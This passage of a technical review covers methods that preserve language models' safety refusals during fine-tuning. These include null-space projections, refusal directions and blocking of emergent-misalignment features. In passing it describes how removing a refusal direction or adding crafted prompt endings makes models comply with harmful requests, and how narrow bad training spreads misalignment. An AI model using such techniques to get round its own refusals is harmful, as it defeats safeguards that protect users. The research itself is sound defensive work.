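and the change $WPu$ doesn't depend on $o$ at all. Suppose a neutral prompt produces $o=(1,0)$, and $W$ has 1 and 2 on its diagonal. The scores for two possible tokens are then 1 and 0. Adding the signal $(0,1)$, which is perpendicular to $o$, changes them to 1 and 2, so the model picks the other token. The protection in these experiments probably came from keeping the signal small, or from the small network predicting little benefit from changing a harmless answer.

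### Keeping refusals while training on something else

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, address the opposite problem with a method called GuardSpace. It records each layer's inputs on harmful prompts that the original model handles safely, and builds a projection $P$ onto their null space. Fine-tuning then trains a LoRA adapter with $P$ on its input side:

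$$h = (W' + BAP)\,x.$$

For any recorded input, $Px=0$, so the adapter contributes nothing however $A$ and $B$ change. As with InfLoRA, this holds for any optimiser.

GuardSpace also starts the adapter from existing weights. It applies SVD to $WC$, where $C$ is the covariance of the layer's inputs on harmful prompts, and builds the adapter from the 128 smallest components. It subtracts $BAP$ from $W$ at the start to get the frozen matrix $W'$, so the model's initial outputs stay the same. Weighting by $C$ addresses a weakness of OSFT and OPLoRA, which choose directions without considering the layer's inputs.

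As a stress test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that was one-tenth unsafe examples and the rest school maths problems. They then gave the models new harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers that a classifier marked as unsafe, and the models' accuracy on maths.

| Model | Unsafe: before | Unsafe: LoRA | Unsafe: GuardSpace | Maths: before | Maths: LoRA | Maths: GuardSpace |
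|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.4 | 56.0 | 3.6 | 13.8 | 23.8 | 28.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 4.8 | 30.0 | 3.2 | 49.0 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 2.0 | 50.0 | 2.8 | 77.2 | 69.8 | 70.2 |

GuardSpace kept the models about as safe as they were before fine-tuning, with little or no loss of maths accuracy compared with LoRA. On Llama, even clean maths data raised the share of unsafe responses to 8.8 percent with LoRA, while the share with GuardSpace was 2.8 percent. Most of the protection came from the projection. In the stress test, removing the projection gave an unsafe share of 52.0 percent, whereas replacing the special starting point with the usual zero start gave 5.2 percent.

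The method needs surprisingly few prompts. The unsafe share on Llama was 24.8 percent with 120 prompts, but stayed between 4 and 6 percent with about 220 or more. The theory assumes that some eigenvalues are exactly zero, which is doubtful even at this scale. Llama-2-7B's activations have 4,096 entries, and 520 prompts of eight tokens each produce 4,160 activations, so a usable null space probably depends on a cut-off below which eigenvalues are treated as zero.

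### Safety over several rounds of fine-tuning

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tests protection of safety training while a model is fine-tuned on a sequence of domains. It computes gradients for the adapter weights on 500 safety examples, which include both refusals and helpful answers to harmless prompts. The main directions of these gradients form each layer's protected subspace, and SafeAnchor removes the part of the new domain's gradient that lies in that subspace. About eight directions per layer held 90 percent of the safety gradients' energy. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) similarly reports that the gradient from a single refusal example lies close to the main directions for a whole batch.

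Strict projection can block too much learning, so SafeAnchor lets part of the protected component through in layers where the safety gradients are weak. It also penalises changes to the model's predictions on the safety examples and retrains on those examples if refusals fall too far. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on medicine, law and code. The safety score averages refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias.

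| Method | Safety | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| O-LoRA | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| Strict projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Projection relaxed by layer | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Full SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Strict projection alone preserved most of the safety score but lowered the score on the new domains by 4.4 points. O-LoRA helped little, as expected, because it separates new adapters from one another but doesn't protect the safety training already in the model. Surprisingly, relaxing the projection improved safety as well as learning. Strict projection may have forced larger movements in the directions it left free, which can also do damage.

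Repeating the safety calculation after each domain also mattered. Without this step, the otherwise complete method scored 80.1 on safety. LoRA usually starts with $B=0$, which makes the gradient for $A$ zero, so the first protected subspace would contain no directions for $A$. After two more domains, finance and science, SafeAnchor scored 81.6 on safety and ordinary LoRA scored 24.9.

### Four tests for a separate safety subspace

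In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that safety occupies its own small part of the weights, although the results above might suggest that it does. They tested five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5.

They located candidate subspaces from weight changes. Subtracting a base model's weights from those of its aligned version, which has been through instruction and safety training, gives an alignment update for each matrix. SVD ranks the update's directions, and the top $k$ output directions form the columns of $U_k$. With $P_k=U_kU_k^\top$, a later fine-tuning update $\Delta$ splits into

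$$P_k\Delta \quad\text{and}\quad (I-P_k)\Delta,$$

the parts inside and outside the candidate subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues added one part at a time back to the aligned model and tested the result. They repeated the analysis with updates from training only on safe answers. For comparison, they used $k$ directions drawn at random from the same SVD, and the top $k$ directions of a random matrix.

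In the first experiment, they fine-tuned one copy of each model on maths problems and another on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. Both updates had about as much energy there as in random subspaces of the same size. But keeping the top alignment directions had more effect than keeping random ones, improving maths after maths training and increasing harmfulness after harmful training.

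The second experiment used a mixture of 80 percent maths problems and 20 percent harmful examples. Removing the top alignment directions reduced both maths accuracy and harmfulness. This was worse than removing random directions, because maths accuracy fell more while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. The table shows results for the reverse operation, keeping only half of the directions, on the smallest Qwen model. Harmfulness is scored from 1 to 5.

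| Part of the mixed update kept | Maths accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the aligned model) | 0.47 | 1.55 |
| Half, from a random matrix | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Half, random alignment directions | 0.53 | 1.63 |
| Half, top alignment directions | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| All | 0.60 | 2.16 |

The third experiment compared the main directions of different updates, using the same overlap measure that O'Neill and colleagues applied to adapters. Two updates can have different numbers of main directions, $k_1$ and $k_2$, so the measure divides by the smaller number, and an overlap of 1 means one subspace contains the other. In a space of $d$ dimensions, random subspaces have an expected overlap of $\max(k_1,k_2)/d$. If there were a shared safety subspace, harmful updates should overlap most with alignment updates, since both change safety. Every pair overlapped more than expected by chance, but the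 largest overlap was between the maths and harmful updates. With the models trained only on safe answers, the largest overlap was between the maths and safety updates.

The last experiment applied the same measure to activations from maths prompts and two sets of harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts. This is weaker evidence, because two groups can share a subspace and still be separable. Suppose harmless prompts produce the activations $(10,1)$ and $(-10,1)$, and harmful ones produce $(10,-1)$ and $(-10,-1)$. Both groups have the same main directions, so their overlap is 1, but the sign of the second entry separates them perfectly.

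### Sufficient protection and specific protection

The two bodies of evidence mostly concern different properties of a protected subspace. A subspace is *sufficient* for a behaviour if keeping updates out of it preserves that behaviour, and *specific* if other learning doesn't require changes within it. Freezing the whole model, for example, is sufficient for safety but not at all specific, because it blocks all other learning too. GuardSpace and SafeAnchor provide evidence of sufficiency, while Ponkshe and colleagues provide evidence against specificity. The finding that safety gradients have only a few main directions doesn't establish specificity, since learning other tasks may require updates in the same directions.

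How much protecting a subspace slows learning depends on the new task. In the three-weight model, protecting the old input $a=(1,1,0)$ is enough to preserve the model's output on it. But the new input $b=(1,0,1)$ overlaps with $a$, so the projection removes a quarter of the first-order progress on $b$. It would remove none of the progress on the new input $(0,0,1)$, which is orthogonal to $a$.

Ponkshe and colleagues go further and conclude that projection is unlikely to suppress harmfulness without a comparable loss of useful learning. GuardSpace's results are evidence against this, and two differences in method may explain them. GuardSpace removes input directions rather than output directions, and it chooses them using activations on harmful prompts rather than an alignment update. It can therefore hold a layer's response to those prompts fixed, whereas removing an alignment update's output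 directions still lets that response change along all other output directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues also projected updates after training, which exaggerates how much projection limits fine-tuning. In the three-weight model, the plain step is $(1,0,1)$. Removing its component along $a$ afterwards leaves $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,1)$, which raises the output on $b$ only to 2.5. Projecting during training moves the weights further in the same direction, and the output reaches the target of 3.

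Researchers disagree about where the subspace lies. *AsFT* (2026) also uses the weight difference between aligned and unaligned models, but treats it as the safe direction for further training. It penalises movement perpendicular to that direction, because such movement quickly damaged safety while movement along it largely did not. This is hard to reconcile with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that harmful training worked especially well along the top alignment directions. However, AsFT applies its penalty during training, while Ponkshe and colleagues filtered finished updates.

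Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, accept that safety and other learning are entangled in the original weights, so their method, WSR-Tune, changes the coordinates. It takes the main directions $U$ of a layer's inputs on safety examples and rewrites the weights as $WU$. It then freezes the 10 percent of entries that most affect the safety loss and trains the rest. They compared several methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on school maths. Attack success is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model didn't refuse, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of disguised request.

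| Method | Attack success | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8 | 41.2 |
| AsFT | 5.3 | 19.7 |
| SafeDelta (filters the update after training) | 5.6 | 19.8 |
| Freezing important weights, original coordinates | 9.2 | 40.4 |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9 | 39.0 |

AsFT and SafeDelta gave the best protection but ended with less than half the maths accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. AsFT didn't reduce accuracy on every model, however. On Qwen2.5-7B it scored 71.6 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. Most of WSR-Tune's benefit on Llama came from freezing important weights, and the new coordinates lowered attack success by only another 2.3 points. The coordinates made a much larger difference in a separate test on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, where freezing 10 percent of the weights gave an attack success of 34.0 percent in the original coordinates and 14.7 percent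 in the new ones.

GuardSpace's small effect on task performance may also depend on the tasks chosen to test it. When an unsafe training example resembles the recorded harmful prompts, the projection removes most of its input to the adapter, so the adapter learns little from it. School maths, film reviews and news topics look quite different from harmful prompts, so the adapter can still learn them almost unhindered. Training a model to classify dangerous requests, or to answer legitimate questions about poisons, would need many of the directions that GuardSpace blocks.

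It is also unclear how much the protection depends on the prompts being harmful. Zhang and colleagues built the projection from several prompt collections, and the one that gave the lowest unsafe share consists of sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic text, not requests for dangerous help. Testing a projection of the same size built from ordinary text would show whether harmful prompts are necessary or whether restricting the adapter's inputs is enough.

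## Whether the subspace of a single concept can be located

Safety training covers many behaviours. A narrower goal is to protect one concept, such as whether a request is harmful, while the network keeps learning everything else. This requires preserving both the number that some layer computes to represent the concept and the way later layers use that number. Even when the concept's direction in the activations is known, keeping it fixed restricts the weights in many directions.

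### Projecting against a readout

Let $v$ be a unit-length readout direction and $h(x;w)$ the layer's activations on input $x$, so that $v\cdot h(x;w)$ is the concept's value. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) stores gradients of the network's outputs, but its algebra works for any number the network computes. Farajtabar and colleagues suggest using the projection wherever new training should interfere as little as possible with what a network has already learned. To apply OGD to a concept, we can choose examples on which the concept's value should stay fixed and store the readout gradient $\nabla_w\,(v\cdot h(x;w))$ for each one instead of an output gradient. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

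This requires one stored vector per example, whereas fully protecting a language model's output would require one for every possible next token in each example. Weights in layers after the readout don't affect it, so the method doesn't constrain them. As with OGD, the protection is only first-order and is limited to the stored examples.

### Two linear layers

Without nonlinear functions, exact protection is possible. Take a network with $h = W_2W_1x$, whose readout is $v^\top W_2W_1x$, and define

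$$u = W_2^\top v.$$

The vector $u$ is the direction in the first layer's output that the readout depends on. Now require every update to satisfy

$$v^\top\Delta W_2 = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad u^\top\Delta W_1 = 0.$$

The first condition keeps $v^\top W_2$ equal to $u^\top$, so $u$ never goes out of date. The new readout is then

$$v^\top(W_2+\Delta W_2)(W_1+\Delta W_1)\,x = u^\top(W_1+\Delta W_1)\,x = u^\top W_1x,$$

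the same as before. This holds for steps of any size and for every input, including inputs that nobody sampled. Gradient projection memory (GPM) removes input directions from an update, but here the projection removes one output direction from each layer.

Suppose $v=(1,0)$, $W_1$ is the identity matrix and

$$W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u=(1,1).$$

On the input $(1,0)$, both layers output $(1,0)$, so the readout is 1. The method allows an update that adds $(1,-1)$ to the first column of $W_1$, because $(1,-1)$ is perpendicular to $u$. After this update, the first layer outputs $(2,-1)$ and the second outputs $(1,-1)$. The readout is still 1, although both layers' activations have changed.

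If both layers have 4,096 inputs and outputs, each condition consists of 4,096 equations, one for each column of the matrix. Protecting a one-dimensional concept therefore removes 8,192 dimensions from the permitted updates. That is 0.024 percent of the 33.6 million weights, so a linear network could protect many concepts before saturation became a problem.

The two conditions are stricter than necessary, because they forbid changes in one layer that would cancel changes in the other. To first order, the condition $v^\top\Delta W_2W_1+u^\top\Delta W_1=0$ is enough, which is 4,096 equations. But this looser condition leaves an error of $v^\top\Delta W_2\Delta W_1$, which grows as the weights move.

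### ReLU units multiply the constraints

A common nonlinear function between layers is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Let $D(x)$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is active on input $x$ and a 0 for each inactive one. The direction to protect in the first layer becomes

$$u(x) = D(x)\,W_2^\top v,$$

which depends on the input. In the example above, it is $(1,1)$ when both hidden units are active, $(1,0)$ when only the first is and $(0,1)$ when only the second is. Protecting the last two as output directions for every input would freeze $W_1$ completely.

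Protecting the readout only on chosen inputs requires fewer constraints. The readout's gradient with respect to $W_1$ is $u(x)\,x^\top$, which gives one constraint per input. In the linear network, a hundred independent input directions give a hundred constraints on $W_1$. With ReLU units, the same directions can combine with a hundred independent vectors $u(x)$ to give 10,000. The number of constraints needed to protect the concept therefore depends on how varied its inputs are.

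Large steps also cause leakage. Suppose the hidden units receive inputs of 1 and 0.5, so both are active and the readout is 1.5. Changing the inputs by $(1,-1)$ is permitted and should leave the readout the same. But the second input becomes −0.5, so its unit switches off and the readout rises to 2.

### Keeping later layers' use of the concept

If the next matrix is $W_3$, the concept contributes $W_3v\,(v\cdot h)$ to its output. An update with $\Delta W_3\,v=0$ preserves this contribution, so protecting the concept requires protecting one input direction in every matrix that reads it.

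Even this does not guarantee the same behaviour. Suppose a unit in the next layer outputs $c$, the concept's value, and another activation $d$ nearly always equals $c$. Training can give $d$ a weight of −1, so that the unit outputs $c-d$, which is almost always zero. The concept's value and its contribution to the unit are unchanged, but the unit no longer responds to the concept. Preventing this would require constraining the unit's output as well.

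### Finding a direction with contrast pairs

The usual way to find $v$ is to compare two sets of prompts that differ in the concept. If $\mu$ is the average activation on harmful requests and $\nu$ the average on harmless ones, the difference-in-means direction is

$$r = \frac{\mu-\nu}{\|\mu-\nu\|}.$$

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also gives a direction.

A direction can separate the two sets accurately even if the network does not use it. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Changing the activations and observing the network's behaviour gives stronger evidence.

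*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used a difference in means to find a direction for refusal. Removing the direction from the activations in every layer, $h\leftarrow h-(h\cdot r)\,r$, made chat models answer many of 100 harmful requests that they normally refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. This is good evidence that the models use the direction. Ponkshe and colleagues found no subspace specific to safety, but the two results are compatible because a direction that controls refusal can also have other uses.

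### Refusal has more than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for refusal directions, vectors that caused refusals when added and harmful answers when removed, with little effect on answers to harmless requests. They then looked for concept cones, which are sets of perpendicular vectors whose combinations with non-negative weights all control refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although more of the combinations worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose.

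Five dimensions would not be hard to protect. The harder problem is that directions that are perpendicular in one layer can still affect each other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means one, yet removing either weakened the other in later layers. This can happen because, as the two-layer derivation shows, a change along another direction in an early layer can reach $v$ through the weights in between.

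They therefore searched for directions that could each be removed without changing the strength of the others in any layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of these together produced more harmful answers than removing the difference-in-means direction. If only that direction were protected, later training could still weaken refusal through the others.

The direction also depends on the kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information. The cosine similarity between two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. But adding any of the directions increased refusals in much the same way on both harmful and harmless prompts, though the style of the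 refusals differed.

Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of internal features shared across categories, plus others specific to each category. That would make the decision to refuse easier to locate than the reason for it, and someone protecting a concept usually cares about the reason.

### What individual neurons show

A neuron here is one hidden unit in a feed-forward layer. It adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, scaled by how strongly it fires. If each concept had its own neurons, protecting those neurons would be simpler than searching for directions. Many researchers thought concepts could not be matched to neurons in this way because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, so they turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features.

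Work from 2026 challenges that view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 percent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7 percent have two related jobs. Cammarata notes that these shares depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

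Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the model's activations. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled at Anthropic. What a neuron added also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. If a concept's direction is similarly stable, one estimate of $v$ might work for several layers.

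A concept may still use many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, though most of them represented something related to the fact. Neurons also serve several purposes. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Freezing that neuron to protect what the model knows about one would restrict learning about the other.

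Estimates of how many neurons matter at once also differ. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a Qwen model in which each token uses only some of the groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. For the same rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. These counts cover everything the model does on a token, so they don't show how many neurons one concept needs, but they suggest that finding a concept means searching more neurons in a larger model.

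*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons probably miss some of the information that the classifiers combine. The study also compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions from pretraining. This should make a concept easier to follow over time, but it also means that new learning may need the neurons that someone wants to freeze.

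### Concept directions move during fine-tuning

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, measured how far the refusal direction moves during fine-tuning. They trained three chat models with LoRA adapters, making ten passes over 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 general dialogues. At several points they recomputed the difference-in-means direction and compared it with the original. It moved in all three models, most during the first pass, and consistently drifted strongly in the deeper layers.

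The old readout can still work after the recomputed direction has drifted. Suppose the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ by $(1,0)$ before fine-tuning and by $(1,1)$ afterwards. The difference-in-means direction has turned by 45 degrees, but the old readout $(1,0)$ still separates the two averages by 1. A later layer that reads only the first entry would receive the same average difference as before.

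Du and colleagues then tested a penalty on changes in the readout itself. For each layer and each token the model learns to write, it compares the current value with the value in the original model:

$$L_{\text{new}} + \alpha\sum_{\ell}\bigl|\,r_\ell\cdot h_\ell - r_\ell\cdot h_\ell^{\text{old}}\,\bigr|.$$

Adding a penalty during training is a softer version of readout-based projection. A weak penalty throughout training preserved some safety, while a strong one preserved more but lowered performance on the new task. The best version used a strong penalty early, when the direction moves fastest, and then switched to ordinary training.

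The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts, many of them disguised, that did not trigger a standard refusal phrase, along with accuracy on the reasoning task.

| Method | Llama 2 7B: harmful | Llama 2 7B: reasoning | Llama 3 8B: harmful | Llama 3 8B: reasoning | Qwen2 7B: harmful | Qwen2 7B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1 | 41.6 | 5.7 | 73.6 | 18.9 | 63.4 |
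| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2 | 66.0 | 71.3 | 76.6 | 69.1 | 75.0 |
| Weak penalty throughout | 28.8 | 66.2 | 62.7 | 76.4 | 36.3 | 74.8 |
| Strong early penalty | 20.5 | 66.4 | 37.9 | 77.0 | 33.5 | 75.6 |
| Strong early penalty and 1,000 safety examples | 12.9 | 67.0 | 9.2 | 76.2 | 17.6 | 76.0 |

The early penalty cut the harmful share by 47 to 67 percent compared with ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the model, without hurting the new task. Most of the fine-tuning data was harmless, so the penalty rarely acted on the prompts where refusal matters. This may be why adding safety examples helped so much. On Llama 2, those examples alone reduced the harmful share to 35.3 percent, so the penalty and the examples both contributed.

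The results support but don't prove the idea that drift in this direction contributes to the loss of safety. The main comparisons don't include an equally strong penalty on a random direction, which would show how much of the benefit comes from restricting the activations in general. The early penalty also made training longer.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

In 2025, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes an unwanted concept's directions from a model's activations during training. The aim is to stop the model from building on that concept while it learns something else, not to protect the concept.

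This turns out to impose some of the constraints derived above. Let $P=I-vv^\top$, and suppose training passes $Ph$ to the next matrix $W_3$ instead of $h$. If $a$ is the input to $W_2$ and $\delta$ the error vector at the output of $W_3$, the gradients are

$$\nabla_{W_3}L=\delta\,(Ph)^\top, \qquad \nabla_{W_2}L=P\,W_3^\top\delta\,a^\top.$$

Under plain gradient descent, the updates therefore satisfy $\Delta W_3\,v=0$ and $v^\top\Delta W_2=0$ without any further projection, but they need not satisfy $u^\top\Delta W_1=0$. In the two-layer example, an error of $(0,g)$ at the second layer's output becomes $W_2^\top(0,g)=(0,g)$ at the first layer's output. Its inner product with $u=(1,1)$ is $g$, so training can still change the readout through $W_1$. The method is also unsuitable when the new task depends on the concept, because the task cannot use the concept while it is missing.

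*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes another approach, which is to find a persona vector, the difference-in-means direction for a character trait, and add it to the activations during fine-tuning. The weights then no longer have to produce a shift along that direction to fit the data.

### Blocking twenty features

The most detailed evidence comes from studies of emergent misalignment, where training a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as giving wrong financial advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified one internal feature, representing a "toxic persona", that controls this behaviour particularly effectively.

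Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, held a set of 20 such features in place during fine-tuning. They chose them from a sparse autoencoder with tens of thousands of features on layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on bad financial advice, and find the features whose average activation changes most on 44 test prompts.
2. Keep the features that cause misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduce it when reversed in the fine-tuned copy.
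3. Rank them by the largest effect they can have without making too many answers incoherent.

They then fine-tuned the original model again with a one-sided penalty. For a feature $z_k$ that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\max(0,\;z_k-z_k^{\text{old}})^2,$$

so the feature may fall freely but not rise above its original value. For features that fall with misalignment, the sign is reversed.

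After one pass over 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, the ordinary model gave misaligned answers to 40 percent of unrelated prompts. A very strong penalty reduced this to 2.8 percent, but 12 percent of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 worked better, reducing misalignment from 38 to 3 percent with almost no extra incoherence. The model still learned to give bad financial advice, as intended.

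The penalty's effect depended on which features it targeted. Penalising random features did not reduce misalignment, and choosing features only by how much they changed partly reduced it. The penalty also worked better than both persona vectors and a general penalty on changes to the model's predictions.

### What happens in longer training

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes, misalignment gradually returned even with strong penalties. Freezing the later layers did not stop it, so getting around the penalty did not require changes to those layers. When they replaced layer 20's activations with the original model's at each generated token, the misalignment disappeared, so the cause lay at or before layer 20.

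A new search of the same layer found other features that could produce misalignment. Penalising these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower in another long run. Misalignment had evidently depended on the blocked features early in training, then developed through other features as training continued. A strict projection would have the same problem, since it removes movement only along the directions it covers.

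No experiment has yet protected one concept through long training. Du and colleagues trained for ten passes on fewer than 17,000 examples, and their best method removed the penalty partway through. Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept their penalty in place, but the behaviour came back. Both studies used penalties rather than the exact output-side projection, which remains untested on a concept in a large model.

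### When the readout tracks something else

A readout can stay fixed while the concept it was meant to measure changes. Suppose one activation represents harm and another a blunt, commanding tone. If every harmful prompt in the sample is also blunt, the difference-in-means direction may be $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Training can then lower the harm activation by 1 and raise the tone activation by 1 without changing the readout.

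The concepts of harmfulness and refusal are easy to confuse. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for them at different positions in the prompt. A disguised request could suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remained, so protecting the refusal readout would not necessarily preserve the model's ability to recognise harm.

The difference-in-means direction for refusal carries other information too. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed it, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell by 3 to 8 points across seven models. Removing the direction they found by gradient descent lowered scores by about 40 percent less.

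The best reply is to choose directions by their effects, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did, instead of by how well they separate two sets of prompts. It also helps to break the correlation in the sample. For example, one could separate harmfulness from refusal by including harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Joad and colleagues already use both groups to test their interventions. Such tests can rule out the alternatives someone has thought of, but they would miss a correlate present in every test.

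### Inputs that nobody sampled

In a nonlinear network, the constraints depend on the inputs used to compute them, and a concept can appear in many forms. If the directions for two kinds of refusal have a cosine similarity of 0.5, protecting one covers only a quarter of the other's squared length. Joad and colleagues saw this in practice. When they removed the direction for safety refusals, refusals of dangerous requests fell sharply, but the models still refused about 30 to 50 percent of requests in categories such as missing information.

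A broader sample reduces this problem. A direction computed from all 11 categories controlled refusal in all of them. Some features also transfer well to new data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found features using financial advice, then reused them while training on six domains, including medicine, law and computer code. Misalignment fell by 93 percent on average, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and success at the trained task fell by about 4 percent.

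These results are encouraging for inputs that resemble the sample, but disguised requests are a harder test. Wollschläger and colleagues built prompt endings that weakened one of their independent refusal directions, and these made the model comply 36 percent of the time. Ordinary harmful prompts would not show how the network responds to such endings, so the sample should include deliberate attempts to defeat the readout. The sample is needed for everything before the matrix that feeds directly into the readout. That matrix needs no sample, because $v^\top\Delta W=0$ holds for every input to it.

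### Concepts that should improve

Preserving a concept exactly also preserves its mistakes and omissions. Suppose $x_1$ indicates a known poison, $x_2$ indicates a newly discovered one, and a linear network's readout for danger is $x_1$. After the discovery, the readout should be $x_1+x_2$. The two-layer projection would prevent this change because it fixes the readout for every possible input.

Protecting the readout only on old examples, where $x_2=0$, would allow the network to learn the right answer, but it would equally allow $x_1-x_2$, which rates a request as safer when the new poison is present. Protecting the readout on a wider range of examples prevents more of these errors but also blocks more correct changes, and a projection cannot distinguish the errors from the correct changes.

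The most promising answer is to protect the cases people are confident about and train the concept on labelled examples of the new ones. In the example, a single input with $x_2=1$ and a target of 1 would be enough to select $x_1+x_2$. A one-sided constraint can also help. On requests known to be harmful, it could let the danger readout rise but not fall, much as gradient episodic memory (GEM) allows old losses to improve. After checking the new answers, developers could recompute the protected subspace to include them, but this would also protect any wrong labels they had missed.
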